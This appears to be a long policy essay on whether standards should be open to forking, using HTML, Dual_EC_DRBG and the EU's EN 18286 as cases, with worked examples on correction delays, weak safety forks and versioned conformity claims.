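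Control of the test can be more damaging than control of the name. In 2005 the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, began writing its own version of Java, called Harmony. Sun offered the test suite only on terms that restricted where people could use the tested software, which Apache's open licence did not allow. Apache protested publicly in 2007 but never got acceptable terms, so it could not show that Harmony was compatible with Java. It retired the project in 2011. Kubernetes avoids this problem by letting anyone run its tests, but the Linux Foundation can still, under its terms, end a company's participation by written notice without giving a reason.

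In the United States and the EU, the owner of a certification mark, a type of trademark for tested products, may not supply the goods or services it certifies. US law also bars the owner from discriminating against anyone who meets the standard. These rules would protect a competitor that passes the official test, but they would not help the hospitals, which object that the test is wrong.

A critic who cannot use the standard's name can still publish a complete corrected text, which a verbatim-only licence would forbid, and explain where it departs from the original. But many customers will ask for the standard they have heard of, and a critic may need years to persuade them to accept another version. Even if customers accepted a fork of EN 18286, it would carry no presumption of conformity in Europe.

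## Does banning modification slow the correction of errors?

An unofficial corrected copy of a standard can be useful if it reaches people well before the official correction. Whether it can do so depends on which part of the correction process takes the most time.

### Four delays

Four things have to happen before a mistake in a standard stops doing harm. Somebody has to find it. The people responsible for the text have to accept that it is a mistake and agree on a remedy. Somebody has to publish the corrected text. Then users have to adopt it, which may mean buying new tools, retraining auditors or rewriting contracts.

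A right to fork hardly affects how easily people find errors, which depends on their being able to read the standard and try it out. It helps most with getting a correction accepted, since a forker needs nobody's consent. It also shortens publication. ISO's two late ballots take twenty weeks in total, while anyone can put an altered copy online in an afternoon.

A fork usually takes longer to be adopted than an official revision. Certifiers, customers and regulators move to the official revision because their contracts and rules already name the issuing body, while a forker has to persuade them one at a time. Users of a fork may also lose legal protection. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, has participants in its work promise free licences to certain patents that its standards depend on. W3C (2010) defended its verbatim-only licence partly by arguing that companies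 using a forked version would generally not benefit from those promises.

### Where a fork stops being faster

Suppose a standard requires developers to check that an AI agent ignores malicious instructions, but only covers instructions in English. An engineer finds that agents that pass are easy to fool in other languages. The remedy is to add tests in ten more languages.

| Delay after the engineer finds the error | Official revision | Fork |
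|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 12 months | none |
| Publication | 6 months | 1 month |
| Adoption | 6 months | unknown |
| Total | 24 months | 1 month plus adoption |

If companies take a year to adopt the fork, they finish in month 13, 11 months ahead of the official route. The fork is faster as long as adoption takes less than 23 months. If the committee cut the combined time for acceptance and publication from 18 months to 5, the official correction would reach everyone by month 11, and that limit would fall to 10 months.

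Some companies would adopt a fork and others wouldn't. Suppose 100 companies follow the standard, and two of them switch to the fork at the end of each month from month 2 to month 18, when the revision comes out. These 34 companies switch in month 10 on average instead of about month 21, so the fork saves them 374 company-months of bad testing (34 × 11). But the fork could also do harm if the other 66 companies put off adopting the revision until they see which version prevails. If they wait more than about 5.7 extra months each (374 ÷ 66), the harm outweighs the benefit.

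All of this assumes that companies are free to adopt the fork. Adding languages only makes the test stricter, so a company can do it and still meet the official standard. If the engineer had instead found that a required test was useless, any company that needed official conformity would have to keep running it until month 18, even if the fork dropped it.

### How HTML stalled

People write web pages in HTML. W3C published version 4.01 in 1999 and then focused on XHTML, a replacement with much stricter rules. One syntax error could stop an XHTML page from loading properly, and many existing pages contained errors.

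Browser makers wanted to extend HTML instead. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, participants voted 11 to 8 against this. W3C wrote in its summary, quoted in O'Reilly's *HTML5*, that it did not "intend to put any resources into" extending HTML for web applications. Two days later, according to The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide*, Ian Hickson of the browser company Opera and a few programmers from Opera and Mozilla set up the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) and began writing their own specification. In an email published in Anne van Kesteren's *WHATWG, W3C, and HTML* (2011), Hickson recalled begging W3C to let them do the work there.

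The people writing the new text also made browsers, so they could try out a feature, see what broke and correct the specification. Meanwhile, W3C's XHTML work was making little progress, according to *HTML5 for Web Designers*. In October 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and W3C's director, admitted that the attempt to move the web away from HTML wasn't working. In 2007 W3C set up a new HTML group, took the WHATWG's text as its starting point and made Hickson the editor. It let the XHTML 2 group lapse in 2009.

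W3C's licence forbade altered copies throughout, so the WHATWG wrote its own text from scratch. It is hard to say how much this slowed the work. Wilson, a Google engineer, thought people could do the same with any other W3C specification, but that for one of any size it would be "an immense amount of work". Gregor, another participant in the mailing-list debates, pointed out that in 2004 there was no large body of good HTML text to copy, and called the fork "unequivocally good". Berjon knew of several attempts to fork W3C specifications and wrote that the restrictive licence had not helped in any of them. Members of W3C's HTML group asked for a new licence in 2009, and W3C's staff were still setting out the choices in *Proposed HTML5 Document License Options* (2011).

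The ban didn't prevent the fork and may not have delayed it much. In 2004 the delay was in getting changes accepted, and the browser makers avoided it because they controlled adoption. It is harder to show that their fork also persuaded W3C sooner, but without it W3C would have had no text to take over in 2007.

Large AI developers control adoption in much the same way, since they decide which tests to run on their own models. But their incentives differ, because a browser maker that departs from the shared text loses users when pages stop working, while a developer that gives itself an easier safety test may notice no harm to itself.

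### The years of two HTML texts

In January 2011 the WHATWG dropped version numbers and began calling its text a "living standard", which the editors change whenever they find something to fix. W3C wanted numbered snapshots, and in 2012 the two groups agreed to work separately again. W3C's HTML5 became an official Recommendation only in October 2014, almost fifteen years after HTML 4.01. By then, web developers had been using HTML5's features for years.

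Browser makers worked from the WHATWG's text, which spells out step by step what a browser should do, while Lawson, a web developer, found the W3C's more useful for people who write pages. Corrections reached the two texts at different speeds. In hsivonen.fi's *Thoughts on HTML5 Becoming a W3C Recommendation*, the browser engineer Henri Sivonen warned developers against using old snapshots, whose bugs newer edits may already have fixed. Sivonen also thought the W3C snapshot had done far too much harm by driving away many of the people who had come over from the WHATWG in 2007.

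But a participant in a mailing-list exchange with van Kesteren reported that some companies couldn't work with a changing text and needed a standard to test against that would stay the same for at least 12 to 24 months. Van Kesteren replied that a snapshot would not be stable either, and cited a W3C group that had drastically changed part of a specification five years after releasing it as a candidate standard.

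In December 2017, according to WHATWG's *Further working mode changes*, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla gave the WHATWG a patent policy and a governing structure. These changes made the WHATWG easier for W3C to deal with, and the two began talks. When they signed an agreement on 28 May 2019, W3C said that having two HTML specifications, both presented as authoritative, was "generally harmful".

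Under the agreement (W3C 2019), the WHATWG is mainly responsible for developing HTML. W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and agreed to endorse snapshots of the WHATWG's text instead. The WHATWG publishes a snapshot about every six months, and W3C expects to endorse at least one a year. The WHATWG has no errata process because its editors fix the living text directly. For urgent mistakes in an endorsed snapshot, W3C keeps an errata page that links to the proposed fix. Corrections therefore appear in the living text as soon as the editors make them, but may take a year or so to reach the endorsed version.

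The agreement between W3C and the WHATWG preserved the right to fork. The joint text has an open licence, and if negotiations fail, W3C may publish its own, different version, in which case the WHATWG may end the agreement. W3C's *HTML publication history* dates the first Recommendation under the new arrangement to 28 January 2021, and W3C's website now identifies the WHATWG's text as the current HTML standard.

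### Dual_EC_DRBG

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, stayed in an official standard for years after experts had warned against it, even though anyone in the United States was free to alter the text. NIST issued the standard, SP 800-90, in June 2006. Works by federal employees have no copyright under US law, so a critic could have published a version without the method.

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. Computers usually make them by stretching a short random secret into a long stream of numbers, and SP 800-90 approved four ways of doing this. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was an odd choice. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes it as much slower than the alternatives, with numbers that were less evenly random.

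It could also contain a back door, as the small numbers from the earlier Diffie-Hellman example show. Suppose the generator has two published constants, 5 and 10, and its current secret is 7. It outputs the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17, and keeps the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14, as its next secret. With numbers of a realistic size, the output alone wouldn't reveal the next secret. But 10 is itself the remainder of 5³, and anyone who knows that exponent can use the output to calculate the remainder of 17³, which is also 14. That person can then predict everything the generator produces. The real constants are two points on a curve, P and Q. Nobody can feasibly work out the hidden number from the points, but whoever chose them could have picked the number first and used it to calculate one point from the other.

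The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, supplied P and Q. In August 2007 two Microsoft engineers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a cryptography conference that whoever picked the points could have kept such a number. They didn't accuse the NSA of doing so, and NIST left the method in place.

Revisions by the issuing body can also add faults, and by then one had made the official text worse. *Dual EC DRBG*, a page on the cryptographer-run website Project Bullrun, reports that the back door in the 2006 version of SP 800-90 was difficult to use if a product mixed in extra data before each block of output. A March 2007 revision removed that difficulty, and ISO's standard on random numbers later included the same change.

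In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the algorithm from a draft in April 2014, "more than six months" after the leaks, as Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) noted. NIST released another draft that November and published the final text in June 2015.

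| Delay | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | June 2006 to August 2007 | 14 months |
| Acceptance | August 2007 to September 2013 | about 6 years |
| Publication of the final text | September 2013 to June 2015 | 21 months |

Adoption overlapped with publication because, according to Route Fifty's *NIST drops crypto algorithm* (2014), NIST advised companies that wanted to keep complying with federal guidance to switch to another algorithm immediately.

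### Would a fork have helped?

A fork of SP 800-90 without the Dual_EC_DRBG generator would have been stricter than the original and easy to follow. According to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*, nobody suspected the standard's other three generators, so anyone who had heard the 2007 warning could avoid Dual_EC_DRBG and still meet the official text without needing a fork.

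The people at risk from Dual_EC_DRBG were mostly those who hadn't heard the warnings about it. RSA Security had made it the default random number generator in a toolkit that other firms built into their products, and few of those firms' customers would have known which generator they were using. NIST explained in 2014 that some products listed Dual_EC_DRBG but used a different generator by default, and that owners of the other products might be able to reconfigure them. A corrected version of the standard on a critic's website would not have reached many of these customers.

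Official certification was a bigger obstacle. Federal agencies buy encryption products certified under a government standard called FIPS 140-2. SP 800-90 let companies generate their own P and Q, which would have shut out anyone holding a secret about the official points. But Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) quotes the rule that products needing FIPS 140-2 certification had to use the official points, so a company that generated its own gave up certification. John Kelsey of NIST said in December 2013 that, as far as the agency knew, nobody had tried generating their own.

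One company, Juniper Networks, did use its own Q in its firewalls, and in 2012 intruders secretly replaced that number with another. Juniper did not announce until December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Its private change might have kept the NSA out, but few outsiders knew about it or could have noticed when the number changed again.

The six years would have been shorter if NIST had decided sooner to stop approving the method. A respected rival body might have forced that decision by publishing a version of the standard without the method and persuading customers to ask for that version. Distrust alone did not produce such a rival. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over DUAL_EC_DRBG*, write of countries that "do not necessarily trust the developer of the cryptographic standard", but NIST's standards have remained in use around the world.

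### How long AI standards take

A formal standard typically takes 24 to 36 months at ISO/IEC and 18 to 48 months at the engineers' association IEEE, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes an open project that extended SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, to cover the datasets and models in an AI system. Anyone could attend the weekly meetings, and 92 people did. The project also took about three years, from 2021 to the release of its text in April 2024.

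Openness did help in two narrower ways. During a year of public consultation, people submitted 20 changes to the AI parts of the text, and the group accepted 16. The project could also release the finished text without waiting for an ISO ballot. ISO had adopted SPDX in 2021, and its edition was still the old one in April 2024, but people could already use the new fields. A company whose contract named the ISO edition might still have had to wait.

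Europe has been slower. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, with an initial deadline of April 2025. The Official Journal listed the first, EN 18286, in October 2026, almost 41 months after the request.

Late standards were one stated reason for postponing part of the European Union's AI Act. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators blame the "delayed preparation of standards", among other things, for a heavier burden on companies than they had expected. They also cite delays with national authorities, guidance, and common specifications, which are requirements that the Commission can issue itself when standards are missing. Duties for high-risk AI systems will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in products such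 as medical devices.

A right to fork could not have prevented this delay, because there was no finished standard to fork. Drafts existed, but companies were waiting for a presumption of conformity, which an outsider's improved draft would not have given them. The delay still suggests that corrections may also be slow. A committee that needs more than three years for a first edition may finish an amendment faster, but it will have the same volunteers and much the same ballots.

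### Whether faster official revisions would be enough

If issuing bodies corrected their standards quickly, there would be less reason to let others do it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists faster development of AI standards as the second of five phases in a roadmap for standards bodies. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, contains a more detailed proposal.

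Wasi and colleagues want a common, machine-readable label for AI systems that reports information such as bias, energy use and the origin of the training data. They would divide the standard behind it into modules that people can update separately. A committee could then correct the module on bias without reopening the one on energy, and a company would not have to recertify its whole system. The standard would set outcomes, such as a threshold for fairness, and leave the methods to developers, so it should contain fewer instructions that go out of date.

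A good official procedure would shorten acceptance and publication, the same delays that a fork shortens. If the committee in the invented example needed 5 months instead of 18, the fork would have only 10 months to win its users, which few forks would manage. For ordinary mistakes that nobody disputes, the official procedure would probably be faster than a fork most of the time.

However, the speed at which companies can adopt official versions limits how often the committee can usefully issue them. If companies need six months to adopt a new version and the committee issues one every four months, they never catch up. Wasi and colleagues concede that very frequent updates would cause "compliance fatigue and certification churn". They propose releasing major versions on multi-year cycles and letting particular fields, such as healthcare, add faster extensions. A mistake in the shared core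 could then go uncorrected for years unless the committee made an exception. HTML can be revised constantly because browsers update themselves and their makers share a large set of automatic tests, but few safety audits work like that.

The proposal is also untested. Wasi and colleagues expect public buyers to begin requiring the labels within one or two years and ISO to ratify the format in four or five, if at all. They describe the process as "constrained by procurement cycles and institutional ratification", so better drafting would do little to speed it up.

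A faster procedure also doesn't help when the issuing body disagrees with its critics. W3C voted down the HTML extensions, and NIST had six years to act on the warning about Dual_EC_DRBG. A right to fork lets the critics publish their own version and may make the body more careful about refusing, but it corrects the mistake in practice only if they can get people to use that version.

Issuing bodies can more easily speed up the corrections they agree with by announcing a mistake before they finish the new text. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG 21 months before it published the final revision, and W3C has a page for urgent HTML errata that serves a similar purpose. A committee in charge of an AI safety standard could publish the same kind of notice within days of accepting that a required test doesn't work. If the standard has legal effect, the regulator would also have to say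 whether companies may skip the test in the meantime.

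## The threat of leaving, and the cost of competing versions

A right to fork can influence an issuing body even if nobody uses it. If contributors can take the text elsewhere, the body risks losing them whenever it ignores their corrections. The same right could leave companies and customers with several competing versions. Much depends on what people lose by leaving the common text, which is usually less for a safety standard than for one that makes products work together.

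### A forkable licence as a promise

Luis Villa, a member of W3C's group on patents and standards, argued in *Forking and Standards* that a right to fork builds trust. People from many organisations write a standard together, often as volunteers, and they need to know that the host organisation won't waste their work. If only the host may publish new versions, nobody else can continue the work when the host fails. Villa saw a forkable licence as W3C's commitment to its contributors: "we will be good stewards - because we know otherwise you'll leave".

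Villa's example was W3C's HTML group. Most of its members blamed W3C for HTML's stagnation between 1999 and 2006, and they voted for permissive licences. Villa thought the vote significant because many of them were paid to build products from the standard, so they had the most to gain from a single stable text. He accepted that a forkable text might be less stable, but thought the realistic alternative might be no W3C text at all, since many of the key engineers barely trusted W3C. He also conceded that other kinds of commitment could work if carefully designed.

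*Governance without rules* (Peterson, 2019), by a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, describes the same discipline in open-source software and explains why standards bodies lack it. Peterson observes that some projects do well with few written rules, even under a dictator, because participants who feel ignored can copy the code and continue the project separately. They seldom do, since this divides the contributors, but the possibility pushes everyone to compromise.

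The writers of an industry standard usually can't move their work in this way. The licence often prevents it, and companies adopt a standard partly because they respect the organisation that published it. An organisation that treats its contributors badly may lose that respect, but too slowly to help people arguing over a particular text. Peterson thinks that standards bodies therefore need formal rules to keep the process fair, even though the rules slow them down.

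This limits the scope of Villa's argument. An open licence removes the copyright obstacle to leaving, but a group that leaves still loses the issuing body's reputation and, for a standard like EN 18286, the original's legal effect.

Forks also face practical obstacles. *Forking Is the Easy Part* (Lane, 2026) describes forking Spectral, a tool that checks descriptions of software interfaces against a set of rules. Lane copied it in an afternoon, then worked out that most users had never chosen Spectral directly. It had reached them inside other tools, so they had no line of their own code to change. In his experience, forks usually fail because switching takes users a day's work and is hard to reverse. Governments and procurement offices also cite specifications without installing anything, and they need a version number and address that will not change. An issuing body whose text appears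 in hundreds of contracts has little to fear from a fork with better wording.

### Who can make the threat

An issuing body will listen most to the adopters it most needs to keep. For HTML these were the browser makers, and for AI they are the large developers, whose systems a safety standard is supposed to constrain. If three of them threatened to write their own standard unless the committee dropped outside testing, the committee might well give in and weaken the standard. People affected by these systems, such as patients and job applicants, can't make such a threat because they don't adopt the standard.

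Large developers don't need a forkable licence to threaten to leave, because they have already written their own safety frameworks and have the staff to write a standard from scratch. An open licence does more for groups without those resources, such as the hospitals in the invented Agent Security Baseline example. It lets them threaten to leave too, though their threat is weaker.

So a right to fork does not replace ballots and balanced committees, because these formal rules protect people who have no way to leave.

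### Berjon's case for allowing forks

In *W3C Specifications Should Use an Open License*, Berjon agrees that fragmentation harms everyone who uses the web, but doubts that forks necessarily cause it. They would if products always followed the standard, but in practice the standard, the products and what users want never quite match, and the gaps show where the standard is wrong. Forking takes a lot of work, so people who do it probably have a real problem. In Berjon's view, a ban on forks keeps the issuing body from learning about that problem.

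Berjon also expects few forks. Forking takes a lot of effort, so a credible threat to fork may be enough to start a negotiation, and each further fork is worth much less than the one before. He thinks people who fork a W3C text have a strong reason to bring their improvements back, because W3C's patent promises don't cover forks.

There is some support for this in software. In 1997 a group of programmers forked GCC, the GNU project's compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run). Two years later the GNU project adopted their version as the official one. Unwanted forks can also fail. In *W3C forks HTML yet again*, van Kesteren (2016) wrote that people who worked with HTML had "soundly ignored" W3C's rival copy, though he was not neutral because he worked on the other text.

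In *The Forks At Helm's Deep*, Berjon goes further and proposes forks as the normal way to record a lasting disagreement. In a committee, whoever complains longest can win because everyone else gets tired. If dissenters have to write and maintain their own version, the more they disagree, the more work they have to do. Browser makers who saw two well-maintained versions of a feature would also know that it wasn't ready to release.

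Berjon concedes that too many differences between versions would be harmful, and that some products, such as accessibility tools, are slow and expensive to update. Their users suffer for longer when versions diverge. Safety audits are more like those tools than like browsers.

### Forking, fragmentation and splintering

Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, offer a less hopeful account of competing versions. They ask why markets often fail to settle on one standard even when products become more useful as more people adopt the same one. By a "fork" they mean a new version that no longer works with the old one, whether or not anybody copied a text. They separate it from two other kinds of failure:

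| Term | What the companies want | Why they don't end up with one standard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forking | One wants compatibility and another doesn't | The second gains from keeping its product separate | In the late 1990s AOL blocked rival services that tried to connect to its instant messenger |
| Fragmentation | All want a common standard, but each prefers its own | A few rivals hold out, each hoping the others will give way | Two types of 56K modem |
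| Splintering | Most would gain from a common standard | Many companies choose separately, and none gains by switching alone | US railways had at least 23 track widths in the 1860s |

In their model, each company gets a private benefit, *b*, from using its preferred technology, perhaps because it holds the patents, and a coordination benefit, *c*, if everyone uses the same one. Suppose there are two companies, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 6. If both adopt the first company's technology, that company earns 8 and the other earns 6. If each uses its own, they earn 2 each.

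Both would prefer either common standard to none, but each wants the other to give way. If they can't settle this in advance, each may hold out in the hope that the other gives way. In the model's uncoordinated equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its odds, each holds out with probability (*b* + *c*)/2*c*, which is two-thirds here. They end up with the same technology only four times in nine, and each earns 4 on average, less than the 6 that the company giving way at the start would have earned. The chance of agreement falls as *b* rises towards *c*, so companies with heavy investments in their own technology are the least likely to agree.

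The 56K modem, which connected home computers to the internet over telephone lines, is Simcoe and Watson's main example of fragmentation. In early 1997, US Robotics sold one design, called X2, and a group led by Rockwell sold another, K56Flex. Within about six months the two designs were similar in quality and price, but customers got the full speed only if their internet provider had equipment for the same design. By October just over half of providers had upgraded, but none of the largest ones had. Some small providers seem to have liked the split because it set them apart from local competitors. In February 1998 the International Telecommunication Union announced a compromise standard, and once it was approved that September, modems sold well.

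A ban on altered copies wouldn't have helped, because each side had built its own design. The railways' dispute wasn't over a text either. Products can fail to work together even when everyone uses the same text. ActivityPub, for example, is a protocol that connects social networks. In *3-Stage Standards Process*, a discussion among its developers, one participant knew of no true forks of the specification but saw a "huge issue" with loose interpretations of it.

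The Unix operating system is a better test, since people did copy and alter it. AT&T licensed the code cheaply in the 1970s but offered no support, and a group at Berkeley developed its own version, BSD. Simcoe and Watson think such experiments probably improved a system AT&T had nearly abandoned. But the split also encouraged rival camps, and computer makers added their own features to each version, which made it harder to move software between them. Simcoe and Watson still think separate versions can be the efficient result when companies value their own versions more than compatibility.

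They warn that their cases aren't a representative sample. The cases also come from markets in which incompatibility is a nuisance that customers notice.

### Why safety standards are different

A compatibility standard partly enforces itself. If a company sells a plug of the wrong shape, for example, its customers will soon complain. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) explains that standards bodies usually can't force anyone to comply, and rely instead on persuasion and on the benefits of using what others use.

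Leaving a safety standard often draws no reaction from others. If a developer starts reporting incidents within 60 days instead of 15, its chatbot still answers questions just as well and works with the same software. Farrell and Simcoe calculate that compatibility standards made up about 43 per cent of American National Standards, and that much of the rest concerned safety and the measurement of performance. The web and the modem, which depend on compatibility, are therefore poor guides to a large part of what standards bodies do.

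Berjon's claim that forks limit themselves is weaker for safety standards. Someone who forks a web standard has to pay to write the new version and then persuade browser makers to support it, whereas someone who forks a safety standard to weaken it may save money from the first day.

### When a weak fork pays

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to businesses. Meeting a strong safety standard would cost it 10, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, and meeting a weak fork would cost 4. Conformity earns the company 8 in extra sales. A share *q* of buyers recognise the weak fork for what it is and pay nothing extra for it, while the rest can't tell the difference. The company's profit from each choice is:

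- strong standard: 8 − 10 = −2
- weak fork: 8(1 − *q*) − 4 = 4 − 8*q*

The strong standard pays better only if −2 is greater than 4 − 8*q*, so *q* must exceed 0.75. That means more than three-quarters of buyers must spot the weak fork and refuse to pay for it.

The company could lose money by following either text, so it might prefer to follow neither and earn 0. Assume for now that a law requires it to follow some published standard but doesn't specify which, and that leaving the market would cost it more than 2.

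Now suppose the strong standard also sets the format in which the chatbot exchanges data with customers' other software. A company that leaves the standard loses 7 because its chatbot no longer works with that software.

| Share of buyers who recognise the fork (*q*) | Strong standard | Weak fork | Weak fork with a compatibility loss of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 4 | −3 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 2 | −5 |
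| 0.5 | −2 | 0 | −7 |
| 0.75 | −2 | −2 | −9 |
| 1 | −2 | −4 | −11 |

With the compatibility loss, the strong standard wins even if no buyer can recognise the fork, as long as the loss is greater than the 6 that the fork saves. The loss also makes the law unnecessary, since a company that followed neither text would lose 7 as well.

Without either the law or the compatibility loss, the company never chooses the strong standard. It follows the weak fork if *q* is below 0.5 and neither text if *q* is above 0.5. A conformity mark would raise *q* by helping buyers tell the two texts apart. If *q* rose above 0.5, the company would drop the weak fork, but it would be no safer because it would then follow neither text. For it to choose the strong standard, the reward for conforming must also exceed the cost of 10. If conformity earned 12, the strong standard would bring a profit of 2 and would be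 more profitable than the fork whenever *q* was above 0.5.

A ban on altered copies has a modest effect in this example. If the company had to spend 1 on rewording the weak rules, the fork would cost 5, and the strong standard would win once *q* exceeded 0.625 instead of 0.75. If ten companies shared the cost of rewording, the threshold would be about 0.74. The ban might also raise *q* a little, because a reworded text looks less like the original.

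### Regulators, liability and rivals

Legal recognition can deter companies from leaving a standard, much as the loss of compatibility does. A company that leaves EN 18286 for a weaker text gives up the presumption of conformity and has to prove in some other way that it meets the AI Act. If that costs more than the weaker text saves, the company will keep to the official standard whether or not its customers can tell the difference. However, a company that leaves for a better text also loses the presumption, so legal recognition discourages good forks too.

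Liability could have a similar effect. If following the weak fork raised the chance of a damages award of 140 by five percentage points, the expected loss would be 7, the same as the compatibility loss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that drug companies face pressures like these and seldom compete by cutting safety. It credits approval rules, liability, reputation, insurers and buyers who prefer proven medicines, and found that AI development largely lacked these pressures.

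Some of this has changed since, but unevenly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord on independent audits doesn't define who may carry them out or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined, which keeps *q* low because buyers can't easily compare the results.

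California has gone further. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that a separate Californian regime would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. If other states passed similar laws with different criteria, companies could face a problem like that of the early railways, in which each state chooses separately and none gains much by switching alone.

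Even well-informed buyers may not care about a weak fork if it endangers other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to prevent them. In the example, a weak fork that caused 20 in harm to strangers would be as profitable as one that caused none. So for a safety standard, *q* has to measure how many buyers both notice the difference and mind it.

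The example also leaves out the company's competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is only a rough guide to how companies behave, but this one suggests that one developer's move to a weak fork could make the next developer more likely to follow.

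Competition among assessors can weaken a standard even if nobody changes it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This is an association, and the facilities weren't choosing between standards, but AI companies, like vehicle owners, will often choose and pay their own assessors.

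Buyers may also reward strictness more than the example allows. In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006), a tough certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more buyers. Sellers with attractive products can use a more lenient certifier, so a famous AI developer might feel the least need for a strict one. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's *Fear of Rejection?* (2008) adds that sellers often try a demanding certifier first and move to an easier one after a rejection, which works best if the rejection stays secret. A company that failed the strong standard could likewise turn to the weak fork. Publishing failed attempts would help buyers notice.

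### Forks that are stricter than the original

A company that follows a purely stricter fork still meets the original standard, so it keeps the 8 in extra sales and any legal or technical benefits. It only has to recover the extra cost. If complying with the fork costs 13 instead of 10, buyers or insurers have to make it worth at least 3 more to the company. A hospital group could do that by requiring the fork in its contracts.

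Two rival standards for American forestry both mainly added requirements between 2008 and 2016, so their competition was not a simple race to the bottom. The Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental groups back, added more than the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the paper industry's trade association set up and which demands less on most ecological questions. The industry's programme was stricter on some matters that also suit timber companies, such as training workers and wasting less of each felled tree.

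These are separately written standards, not forks, and stricter wording doesn't prove that forests were better protected. The Council also had help that a new AI safety standard might not get. Home Depot, a large hardware chain, wrote the Council's standard into its wood-buying policy, although most of its suppliers resisted at first.

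## What a conformity claim says when the standard has versions

A buyer who asks for a standard, as Home Depot did for its wood, still has to find out whether each supplier meets it. Suppliers usually respond with a conformity claim. If the standard has several versions or forks, a claim that gives only the standard's title is too vague to check.

### The five parts of a claim

A complete claim names the system or organisation assessed, the standard and its version, the assessor, and the date. An invented example is "On 3 November 2026, Northgate Testing found that release 5 of the Quill email agent met the Mail Agent Standard, version 1.1." Leaving out each part causes a different problem.

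People tend to read a claim too broadly when its exact scope isn't stated. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 had each provider decide which of its AI systems the quality management system covers. A company with ten systems might include only its tool for ranking job applicants and then announce "we meet EN 18286". A customer using one of the other nine would learn nothing about that system from the announcement.

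Standards can have confusingly similar names. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 and EN 18286:2026 are both European standards from 2026 about managing AI, but only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity. A company that advertises itself as "certified to the European AI standard" could mean either.

Versions differ even when the title stays the same. The scope of the draft EN 18286 covered defining, implementing, maintaining and improving a quality management system. The final scope, as iTeh Standards gives it, leaves out improvement and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations supplying high-risk systems. Clause numbers change too. The draft's definition of "quality" refers readers to entry 3.1.27 for the meaning of "regulatory requirements", but 3.1.27 defines "scope" and the right entry is 3.1.24. Presumably somebody renumbered the list. An audit report that cites clause numbers is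 hard to use unless it also gives the version. According to its cover, the draft "shall not be referred to as a European Standard", so a company that checked itself against the draft could not claim to meet a European standard.

If a claim doesn't name the assessor, buyers can't tell how independent the check was. The assessor can be the company itself, a customer or an outside body. Smith explains that under the AI Act the providers of most high-risk systems check their own quality management, while notified bodies, independent organisations authorised by governments, assess biometric identification systems. A notified body also monitors the approved system and assesses proposed changes to it. A company could claim "We meet EN 18286:2026" after either kind of check.

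The date of a conformity claim matters even when nothing else about the claim is in doubt. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, three months before the Official Journal listed it on 14 October. A company could truthfully have claimed in August that it met the standard, but it would have had no presumption of conformity until October. A claim from last year may also describe a model that the company has since replaced.

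### When a claim carries over to another text

A company that has passed version S can claim conformity with version T without a new assessment when every system that passes S also passes T, or P(S) ⊆ P(T) in the notation used earlier.

| How the new version changes the old one | Does a claim for the old version hold for the new one? | Does a claim for the new version hold for the old one? |
|---|---|---|
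| Tightening | Not automatically | Yes |
| Loosening | Yes | Not automatically |
| No difference to who passes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed | Not automatically | Not automatically |

A developer that reports incidents within 5 days still meets the older version of the standard, which allows 15. A developer that met the 15-day limit may or may not meet the 5-day one, so somebody has to check.

The check against a new version can be short. If the new version S′ keeps every old requirement and adds one, R, then P(S′) = P(S) ∩ P(R), so an assessor who trusts the earlier result only has to check R, as long as the system hasn't changed since. Issuing bodies therefore have a good reason to publish a list of changes with each revision. If the committee has rewritten the whole text, the assessor may have to start again.

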